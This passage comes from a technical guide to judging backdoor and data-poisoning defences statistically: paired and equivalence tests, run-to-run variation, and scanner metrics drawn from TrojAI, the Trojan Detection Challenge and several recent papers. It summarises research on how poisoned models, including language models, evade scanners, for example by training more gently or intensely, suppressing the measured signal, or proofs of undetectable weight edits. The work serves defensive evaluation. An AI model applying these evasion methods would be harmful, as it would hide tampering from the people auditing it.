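If the two models' errors are unrelated, the paired test needs as many messages as each separate sample did, but testers label only half as many in total because both models use the same ones. A paired test would need more messages only if the models tended to err on different ones. Testers can estimate d by comparing two reference models, though a poisoned model may disagree with a clean one more often than two clean models do with each other.

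McNemar's test compares only two finished models. It may correctly show that the suspect model raises more false alarms than one reference model, even though a model from another clean training run would have raised just as many.

### Reporting several training runs

Suppose the detection rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points around a mean of 90%. If a tester trains R models and tests each on m new harmful messages, the standard error of the average detection rate is

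√(σ²/R + 0.9 × 0.1/(R × m))

where σ = 0.03 is the standard deviation between runs.

| Training runs | Messages per run | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.0 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.0 point |

With a single training run, testing on ten times as many messages barely reduces the error, while dividing the original 10,000 messages among ten runs reduces it by two thirds. A single run also isn't enough to calculate σ, the standard deviation between runs.

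The intrusion detector of Ajmal and colleagues averaged 85.5% when clean, with a standard deviation of 8.0 points, and 76.4% at the highest level of poisoning. A 95% interval for the loss runs from about −1 to 19 points, so five runs of each kind were too few to establish a nine-point drop. In general, comparing five runs with five others gives 80% power only for differences of about two standard deviations or more. The evaluation plan for the filter also uses five runs per condition, so it could reliably detect a five-point loss only if the standard deviation between runs were 2.5 points or less.

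Judging a single suspect model is harder still, because it has to stand out from individual clean runs and not just from their average. If results follow a normal distribution, the 95% range for one more clean run after five reference runs is

average ± 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5)

or about three standard deviations (s) either side. For the intrusion detector, that range starts at 61%. It also ends at 110%, so the normal distribution is clearly a poor fit.

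Ranking the models avoids this assumption. If the suspect is clean and comes from the same training procedure as R reference models, the chance that it ranks worst is 1/(R + 1). With five reference models, that chance is 17%, so ranking last proves little. The tester needs 19 reference models to reduce that chance to 5%.

Reports should show the result of every run, because averages can hide the failures that matter most. Consider two training procedures, each tested with 400 poisoned messages:

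| | Detection rate in each run | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | 80%, 81%, 80%, 81%, 80% | 80.4% | 0.5 points |
| Procedure B | 88%, 91%, 90%, 92%, 41% | 80.4% | 22 points |

Both procedures meet the plan's requirement of an average of at least 80%. But a developer who trains once with procedure B and deploys the result may get a filter that misses 59% of attacks. The plan should also set a limit for the worst run and state the number of runs, because the worst result tends to get worse as a tester makes more runs. After five runs, there is still a one in six chance that the next will be worse than any of them.

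The report should also state whether the spread is a standard deviation or a standard error. The standard deviation describes how much individual runs differ, while the standard error describes the uncertainty of their average and is smaller by a factor of √R. For procedure B, the standard deviation is 22 points and the standard error is 10. Readers who took an unlabelled "± 10" for the standard deviation would think the procedure much more consistent than it is.

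### Why "no significant difference" does not clear a model

A test may find no significant difference because the models are alike or because the test was too small to detect a difference. Reporting such a result as "no difference" is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature, according to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026).

*Poisoned Acoustics* describes the vehicle network's accuracy after poisoning as "statistically indistinguishable" from the clean network's. Trucks are 2.7% of the clips, so the 39 trucks in the test set imply about 1,440 test clips. If one clean and one poisoned model were each tested on a separate sample of that size, the 95% margin of error for the difference in accuracy would be about 2.4 points. Misclassifying every truck would lower accuracy by at most 2.7 points, and a significance test at that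 level would miss a drop that large about four times in ten. The preprint doesn't report how much accuracy varied between training runs, so readers can't check its claim that this variation would hide the loss.

In an equivalence test, the data must show that two models perform about the same, rather than that they differ. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest. Otherwise, a tester could widen it until the model passed. Tomek and colleagues explain the usual procedure, which is two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true difference could be above the upper margin, and the other whether it could be below the lower one. If both are rejected at the 5% level, the models count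 as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margins.

The table shows three comparisons of detection rates with a margin of 5 points. Each model has its own sample of harmful messages.

| Messages per model | Reference | Suspect | 90% interval for the change (points) | Significant difference at 5%? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
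| 100 | 90% | 84% | −13.8 to +1.8 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 90% | 88.5% | −3.8 to +0.8 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 90% | 88.5% | −2.2 to −0.8 | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows both show "no significant difference", but only the second is reassuring. In the third row, the suspect is almost certainly worse, but by an amount the tester had decided to accept.

A security test often needs only one of the two one-sided tests, because an improvement in the detection rate is no reason to reject a model. The filter's evaluation plan already works this way, since it doesn't count a result as a pass when the margin of error includes a limit. The table below gives approximate sample sizes for the plan's criteria when the suspect model is truly as good as the reference. It assumes a reference detection rate of 90%, a clean floor of 12%, and separate samples for each model when two are compared.

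| Criterion | Items for an 80% chance of passing | Items for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at most 5 points below the reference | 450 harmful | 780 harmful |
| Detection rate in one group at most 10 points below | 110 harmful in that group | 195 harmful in that group |
| FPR no higher than 1.5%, if it is really 1% | 3,200 harmless | 5,300 harmless |
| ASR for one trigger at most 10 points above the clean floor | 130 triggered | 230 triggered |

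The 95% column is the better guide. A clean model with an 80% chance of meeting each of four independent criteria would meet all four only 41% of the time, compared with 81% if each chance were 95%.

Equivalence depends on the measure as well as the margin. At 1% prevalence, the example filter's overall accuracy is only 0.9 points higher than that of a filter that catches no attacks and raises the same false alarms. With a one-point margin for overall accuracy, a large enough test would show the two to be equivalent. The tester therefore has to set margins for the detection rate, for each important group and for items with candidate triggers.

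## Judging tools that search for poisoned models and training data

Comparing one suspect model with a set of reference models takes a lot of training, so an organisation that downloads hundreds of models can't do it for each one. A model scanner is meant to save that work by returning a verdict on each model, or a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be poisoned. Many scanners use one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal numbers, often with a classifier trained on other models. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that makes the model give one particular wrong answer.

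### Counting models instead of messages

In a scanner's error table, each item is a whole model. Suppose 1 in 1,000 models in a public collection is poisoned, and a scanner flags 90% of the poisoned models and 5% of the clean ones. For 100,000 models, the expected counts are:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Passed | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

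Only 1.8% of the scanner's alarms are right, but 94.7% would be right on a test set that is half poisoned.

An alarm therefore justifies investigating a model, but usually not rejecting it outright. Trigger inversion makes the investigation easier because it produces a candidate trigger, which the tester can try on fresh items with both the suspect model and a clean one. If this follow-up confirmed 90% of the flagged models that were poisoned and 1% of those that were clean, it would leave 81 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so 62% of the remaining alarms would be correct. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors.

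### TrojAI's hidden test models

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators tested scanners in TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them poisoned, for tasks that included classifying images, analysing text and detecting malware. In each round, they published some models for teams to develop scanners on and kept the rest secret.

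Teams submitted their scanners as software packages, which NIST ran on its own computers without network access, so teams could not study a hidden model by hand or adjust a scanner while it ran. But they could submit roughly every 12 hours and see their scores, so they could gradually adapt a scanner to the hidden test set. The evaluators kept a third set, the holdout, to check for this.

Even these collections are too small to show that a scanner's false positive rate is low enough for a large public collection. For half of the alarms in the example to be right, the rate would have to be about 0.09%. Showing that with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI's largest test set had 504 models. If half were clean, a scanner that made no errors on the set could still have a false positive rate as high as 1.2%. At that rate, if 1 model in 1,000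 were poisoned, as few as 8% of alarms might be right.

The evaluators also had trouble deciding what counted as a false alarm. A network that keeps misclassifying one kind of input may have a backdoor or may be badly trained. Clean networks can also respond to patterns that someone computes after training to fool them. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout the programme and say that many were ordinary misclassification errors. To reduce this confusion, the evaluators trained models to be accurate and to resist such patterns, and left out models that missed their accuracy requirement. This makes the test a fairer measure of backdoor detection, but a scanner may raise more false alarms on ordinary clean models, which nobody has selected in this way.

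Some clean models have what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A model might learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. The answer key lists such a model as clean, so flagging it counts as an error, although an operator might be glad of the warning. An evaluation would be more informative if it separated alarms on clean models where the scanner's candidate trigger works on fresh items from those where it doesn't. Both kinds are false alarms if the operator wants to know whether the supplier tampered with the model, but only the second kind is if the operator wants to know whether the model is safe.

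### Cross-entropy, Brier score and AUC

TrojAI scanners return a probability q that a model is poisoned. Write y = 1 for a poisoned model and y = 0 for a clean one. Two of the programme's measures compare q with y and average the result over all models:

cross-entropy = −[y × ln q + (1 − y) × ln(1 − q)]

Brier score = (q − y)²

Lower is better for both cross-entropy and the Brier score. They differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a scanner gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of being poisoned, the cross-entropy is 2.3 and the Brier score is 0.81. At a probability of 1, the cross-entropy is infinite and the Brier score is 1. The third measure, AUC, depends only on how the scanner ranks the models.

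This table shows how four hypothetical scanners score on a test set in which half the models are poisoned. The last column shows the results if an operator flags every model whose estimated probability of being poisoned is above 0.5.

| Scanner's answers | Cross-entropy | Brier score | AUC | TPR and FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.1, right for 90% of each class | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 90%, 10% |
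| 0.999 or 0.001, right for the same models | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 90%, 10% |
| Always 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0%, 0% |
| 0.02 for poisoned models, 0.01 for clean ones | 1.96 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0%, 0% |

The first two scanners give the same verdicts, but by cross-entropy the second is no better than one that always answers 0.5. TrojAI first ranked scanners by cross-entropy, with a target of 0.345 in early rounds, half the score of a scanner that always answers 0.5. Reese and colleagues found that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, and that many learned to avoid extreme values. The programme eventually made AUC its main measure.

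AUC fixed that problem but, as the last row shows, a scanner with a perfect AUC may still flag nothing at the obvious threshold. An operator also has to set a threshold, using clean models similar to the ones the scanner will examine. Results for a weight-analysis scanner show why both AUC and cross-entropy are worth reporting. In one malware round, it had an AUC of 0.72 and a cross-entropy of 0.97, so it ranked models better than chance, but its probabilities were worse than answering 0.5 every time. In two other rounds its AUC was 0.95, while its cross-entropy was 0.09 in one and 0.23 in the other.

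Some scanners in an early image round returned only 0.1 or 0.9 for the hidden test models. A scanner like that has one useful operating point, and its AUC is the average of its detection rate and its success rate on clean models. Reporting its detection rate and false positive rate would describe it better.

The programme's leaderboard lists a 95% confidence interval for cross-entropy but only single values for the Brier score and AUC, according to NIST's guide to it, *Results*. The uncertainty in AUC can be large. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.95 measured on 120 poisoned and 120 clean models has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.92 to 0.98. One of the language-model rounds had only 12 test models. If six were poisoned, a scanner that guessed at random would have an expected AUC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.17.

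The main results table also shows only each team's best submission, which favours teams that made many attempts and got lucky with one. The intervals apply only to other models of the kind tested, and NIST warns that the scores don't indicate how good a scanner is in general.

### Scanners that worked for only one round

The TrojAI evaluators ran the scanners from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two to see how far their scores carried over. One team's scanners did well on the third round, the round they were built for, but poorly on the second and fourth. Another team's fourth-round scanners did well on that round but not on the earlier two. The best team improved over time. Its second-round scanners did poorly on fourth-round models, but some of its fourth-round scanners also did well on the second round and reasonably on the third.

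All three rounds involved the same task, so the failures came from smaller differences, such as the triggers and the design of the networks. A test set can cover only a tiny part of that variety. The evaluators estimated that the settings available for the fourth round allowed about 900 million different models, of which they could analyse around 300.

A second check compared scores on the published, test and holdout models of the fourth round. Several submissions did much better on the published models than on the hidden ones, so developers' scores on their own training models deserve little trust. Scores on the test and holdout models were similar, which suggests that developers hadn't tailored their scanners to the test set through repeated submissions.

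Combining scanners doesn't reliably solve the problem. In one TrojAI experiment, the cross-entropy of the best single scanners changed by an average of 13% between the test and holdout models, while that of one kind of combination changed by 60%. The scanners' outputs were also strongly correlated (above 0.6 on average). A second scanner's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the follow-up calculation above would be too optimistic for two similar scanners. Results were better in a different experiment, which combined scanners from several teams by having many decision trees vote.

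The way evaluators build the test models can also make detection too easy. In one language-model round, a planted trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". A poisoned model had been trained on the phrase so often that it would supply the last two words when given only "mercury". A scanner could find the trigger by looking for phrases that the model completed too readily, so the evaluators had to change how they planted backdoors. Weight analysis was also easier when all the models in a round started from one public model, because the scanner could compare their weights with the original's.

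### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The competition described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) used AUC from the start. Its main track had 3,000 image networks, half of them poisoned, split equally among training, validation and test sets. The organisers planted the backdoors using methods meant to make them hard to find. In a separate track, teams tried to plant backdoors that existing scanners would miss, and a final round used one of the best methods from that track.

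| | Main track, AUC | Final round, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Three best teams | 99.5% to 99.98% | 99.7% to 100% |
| Three existing scanners | 62.9% to 73.7% | 49.0% to 60.3% |

In the final round, the existing scanners performed close to chance, but the best teams separated the poisoned networks from the clean ones almost perfectly. So a backdoor that defeats today's scanners may still leave traces that a better scanner can find. But the evasion track's results suggest that attackers can also make backdoors much harder to detect. The highest AUC that any of the organisers' three detectors reached was 94.1% against ordinary backdoors but only 49.3% against the winning team's.

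The scanners with near-perfect scores in the main track might not do as well in an audit. The teams had 1,000 labelled training networks from the same sources as the test networks, while an auditor rarely has examples of an unknown attacker's work. The organisers made the poisoned networks by training clean ones further. If the clean networks in such a test haven't had comparable extra training, a scanner can score well by detecting the extra training instead of the backdoor. Giving some clean networks the same extra training on clean data would rule this out.

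### Backdoors trained more gently or more intensely

Attackers can make ordinary backdoors harder to detect by changing only how intensely the model trains on the poisoned data. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, using two trigger-inversion scanners and one weight-analysis scanner on two text datasets with three kinds of trigger, 18 combinations in all. In 12 of them, both gentler and more intense training made backdoors harder to detect than the usual training did. In the most extreme case, the weight-analysis scanner's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

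The researchers trace the failures to different causes. After gentle training, the model responded to the trigger strongly enough for the attack to work but less strongly than usual, so a scanner that found the trigger might not flag it. After intense training, the model responded to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar patterns, so trigger inversion had no hints to guide its search. Intense training also changed the model's weights so much that they no longer resembled those of the poisoned models used to train the weight-analysis scanner.

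Yan and colleagues use "detection accuracy" to mean the share of poisoned models that a scanner flags, so a scanner that flagged every model would score 100%. The drop to 0% is still strong evidence of a failure, because missing every backdoor is unacceptable whatever the false positive rate. One scanner already found almost none of the ordinary backdoors in film reviews, so its detection could hardly get worse. Counting only the combinations where detection became harder therefore understates how often the scanners failed.

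The strength of the backdoors in a test set matters for the same reason. In the Trojan Detection Challenge's evasion track, each trigger had to work more than 97% of the time, while Yan and colleagues stopped both the usual and the gentle training once the trigger worked 70% of the time. A weaker backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. If a trigger gets 20% of harmful messages past a filter, and the outcomes are independent, someone who sends ten such messages has an 89% chance of getting at least one through. A scanner's detection rate should therefore be reported with the range of attack success rates among the poisoned models, preferably with separate results for weak and strong backdoors.

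Model size can also differ between the test and real use. Khilar, whose scanner is described next, cites earlier work on detecting poisoned add-ons for language models. In that work, the AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion, and thresholds set for one size didn't suit the other. The TrojAI evaluators also found that weight analysis worked best on small models and much worse on large ones, while trigger inversion held up better as models grew.

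### False alarms on clean models with unusual training

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a way to search for a trigger phrase without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of the public model it was fine-tuned from and measures how strongly the changes respond to each token in the vocabulary. Training a clean model also produces some of these responses, so the method measures them in several clean models and ranks the suspect's tokens by how far their responses exceed the clean average.

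Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before building the test backdoors, which removes a common source of inflated results. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. That result alone supports a success rate of at least 81% for backdoors of this kind. It doesn't show how often the method raises false alarms, because some token always ranks first, even in a clean model.

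The method was tested for false alarms on six clean models. Without a correction, it flagged two of them. According to Khilar, this happened because training had changed the suspect models' weights by a different overall amount than those of the clean models used for comparison. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the method flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor.

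The correction makes sense, but six models are very few. Two false alarms in six are compatible with a true false positive rate anywhere from 4% to 78%, and zero in six is compatible with any rate up to 39%. If both tests used the same six models, only two verdicts changed, and two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance. The result identifies a likely cause of false alarms, but it doesn't show that the remaining rate is low enough to use the method on a large collection.

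A scanner test should include clean models that vary as much as the poisoned ones do. Some should be trained for longer than usual, some for less time, and some on unusual but harmless data. Otherwise the scanner may learn to flag anything unfamiliar, and it could still have a high detection rate in a test where only the poisoned models are unfamiliar.

Khilar also tested attackers who know the method. One kind of attack reduced the recoveries to 0 of 16, although some versions also destroyed the backdoor. In another, the attacker trained the model to keep the measured signal low, and the method failed on all eight models, while the trigger still worked every time and clean accuracy didn't change. The 14 successes therefore show how the method performs against attackers who don't know about it or don't try to avoid it.

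### Repairing a model that may be clean

Some tools go on to repair the model, and a false alarm can then damage a model that had nothing wrong with it. TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

For clean models, the first factor is set to 1, so the score is the share of its accuracy that the model keeps after the repair. A tool that returns every model unchanged scores 0 on poisoned models and 1 on clean ones.

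Reese and colleagues reproduce a leaderboard for repaired language models, with entries from late 2024. Instead of accuracy, the leaderboard uses the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The published averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models were poisoned and nine were clean. If fidelity is averaged over all 21, a tool that leaves every model unchanged scores 9/21, or 0.43.

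| Entry | ASR after repair | Exam score after repair | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair (calculated) | unchanged | unchanged | 0.43 |
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Lowest attack success rate | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

The winning entry scored only 0.09 more than doing nothing, and the trigger still worked about two thirds of the time. The last-place entry reduced the attack success rate most, but its models did no better on the exam than random guessing, and it still earned more than half of the winner's score. The leaderboard lists separate figures for poisoned and clean models beside the combined score, and these make both problems obvious.

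*LoRA as Oracle* describes a tool that is supposed to avoid needless damage by doing nothing when it is unsure. It trains small add-ons to the suspect model in two different ways, and each way nominates the class that an attacker most likely chose. If the two agree, the tool commits to that class. If they disagree, it considers about two candidates. These are the results for 89 poisoned image classifiers:

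| Nominations | Models | Attacker's class among the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 62 | 61 (98.4%) |
| Disagree | 27 | 17 (63.0%) |
| All | 89 | 78 (87.6%) |

If a model is poisoned, agreement between the two methods is a useful sign of which class to repair. It isn't yet evidence that the model is poisoned, because the tool also ranks the classes of a clean model, and both methods might pick the same odd-looking class. *LoRA as Oracle* claims that its tool is the only one tested that both removes backdoors and leaves a clean model intact. Judging that claim requires knowing how many clean models were tested, how often the tool tried to repair one, and how much accuracy each of those models lost. It also requires the share of poisoned models that the tool left alone, since a tool that never repaired anything would also leave every clean model intact.

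The damage from false alarms adds up when poisoned models are rare. In the collection of 100,000 models, repairing every flagged model would alter 4,995 clean models to fix at most 90 poisoned ones.

### What undetectability proofs imply for a measured rate

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker who can edit the weights of some standard image classifiers can hide a backdoor that no efficient test can reliably detect, even by comparing the altered model with a clean one. Earlier proofs of this strength applied to much simpler networks. The new proof assumes that a certain statistical problem is too hard to solve efficiently, which is widely accepted but unproven.

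In terms of the error table, the proof says that for these backdoors

TPR − FPR ≤ ε

for any efficient scanner, where ε shrinks towards zero as the network's layers get wider. A scanner can still flag 90% of such models, but only if it also flags about 90% of the clean ones. In experiments with three existing scanners, the average difference was 0.12. That would be the result if, for example, a scanner flagged 17% of the backdoored models and 5% of the clean ones.

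No measured detection rate can therefore apply to all backdoors. Suppose a scanner detects 90% of ordinary backdoors with a false positive rate of 5%, and a share u of the poisoned models in circulation have undetectable ones. Ignoring ε, its overall detection rate is

(1 − u) × 90% + u × 5%

or 73% if u is 20%. Scanning more models can't reveal u, because the scanner treats the undetectable backdoors like clean models.

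The proof has practical limits. It compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has random noise added to its weights, so a buyer who accepts only exact copies of a trusted published model would reject both. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, the edited models were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, which a buyer with a reference model might notice. The attacker also has to edit the weights. Khilar cites a theoretical argument that backdoors planted only through poisoned training data may always be recoverable from the weights. Someone who controls where a model comes from and how it was trained can therefore rule out attacks that no scanner could find.

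### Searching the training data

A developer who has the training data can look for poisoned examples and remove them before training. The error table then counts training examples, and the results are easy to misjudge. Suppose 250 of 100,000 training messages are poisoned, and a search tool flags 90% of the poisoned messages and 5% of the clean ones. If the developer removes every flagged message, 225 poisoned messages and about 4,990 clean ones are gone, and 25 poisoned messages remain.

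Whether 25 are too many depends on the attack. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted needed between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so removing 90% of 250 would probably have prevented it. If the attacker had started with 2,500, the same 90% detection rate would have left 250, and the backdoor would probably have survived. Whether the search worked therefore depends on how a model retrained on the remaining data behaves. In Dey and Islam's label audit, two tools with nearly the same AUC left very different attack success rates after retraining.

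Results from balanced datasets may not hold for real ones either. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing search tools on handwritten digits after shrinking nine of the ten classes. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. Each cell gives the share of poisoned examples flagged, then the share of clean examples flagged.

| Imbalance ratio | AC | ASSET | SCALE-UP |
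|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8%, 10.4% | 88.1%, 38.0% | 98.9%, 17.5% |
| 10 | 57.2%, 8.9% | 97.5%, 53.1% | 100%, 56.8% |
| 100 | 31.5%, 0.8% | 33.3%, 52.7% | 100%, 84.3% |
| 200 | 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.1%, 0.2% |

SCALE-UP flags most of the clean data at a ratio of 100, so its perfect detection rate there is misleading. At a ratio of 200, it flags almost nothing. ASSET does worse than chance at a ratio of 100, because it flags clean examples more often than poisoned ones.

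Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to the tools' reliance on patterns across whole classes, which are hard to estimate when a class has few examples. That fits the gradual decline of AC, but it is less clear why all three tools stop flagging anything at the same ratio. There may be a common cause, such as the network having learned too little about the small classes. Its confusion matrix would help to settle this.

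The same number of poisoned examples also produced a higher attack success rate when the data were less balanced. The attack makes the network assign items from small classes to the large one, which networks trained on unbalanced data tend to do even without poisoning. Part of the increase could therefore be ordinary error, as in the vehicle experiment, so the same rate should be measured on an unpoisoned network at each imbalance ratio.

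Lin and colleagues' own tool, RPP, examines each example separately. It adds random noise to an image many times and measures how much the network's probabilities change. A trigger tends to keep the answer stable, so the tool flags images whose probabilities change unusually little. It uses a trusted clean set from the same distribution to set the threshold so that about a chosen percentage of clean images are flagged. They report that RPP detected poisoned examples better than existing defences across five image collections and ten attacks, particularly on unbalanced data.

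Limiting the overall false positive rate doesn't protect small classes. If one class is 200 times the size of each of the other nine, those nine make up only 4.3% of the data, so a tool could delete every clean example in them and still have a false positive rate below 5%. A developer should check the share of clean examples removed from each class before retraining.

The retrained model needs the same tests as any other suspect model, over several training runs. In a simulation, it also helps to train comparison models after deleting examples at random, with as many taken from each class as the tool removed. If the attack success rate is as low in those models as in the cleaned ones, the tool's choice of examples didn't matter. If they keep the backdoor and the cleaned models don't, the tool found enough of the poison to remove it.
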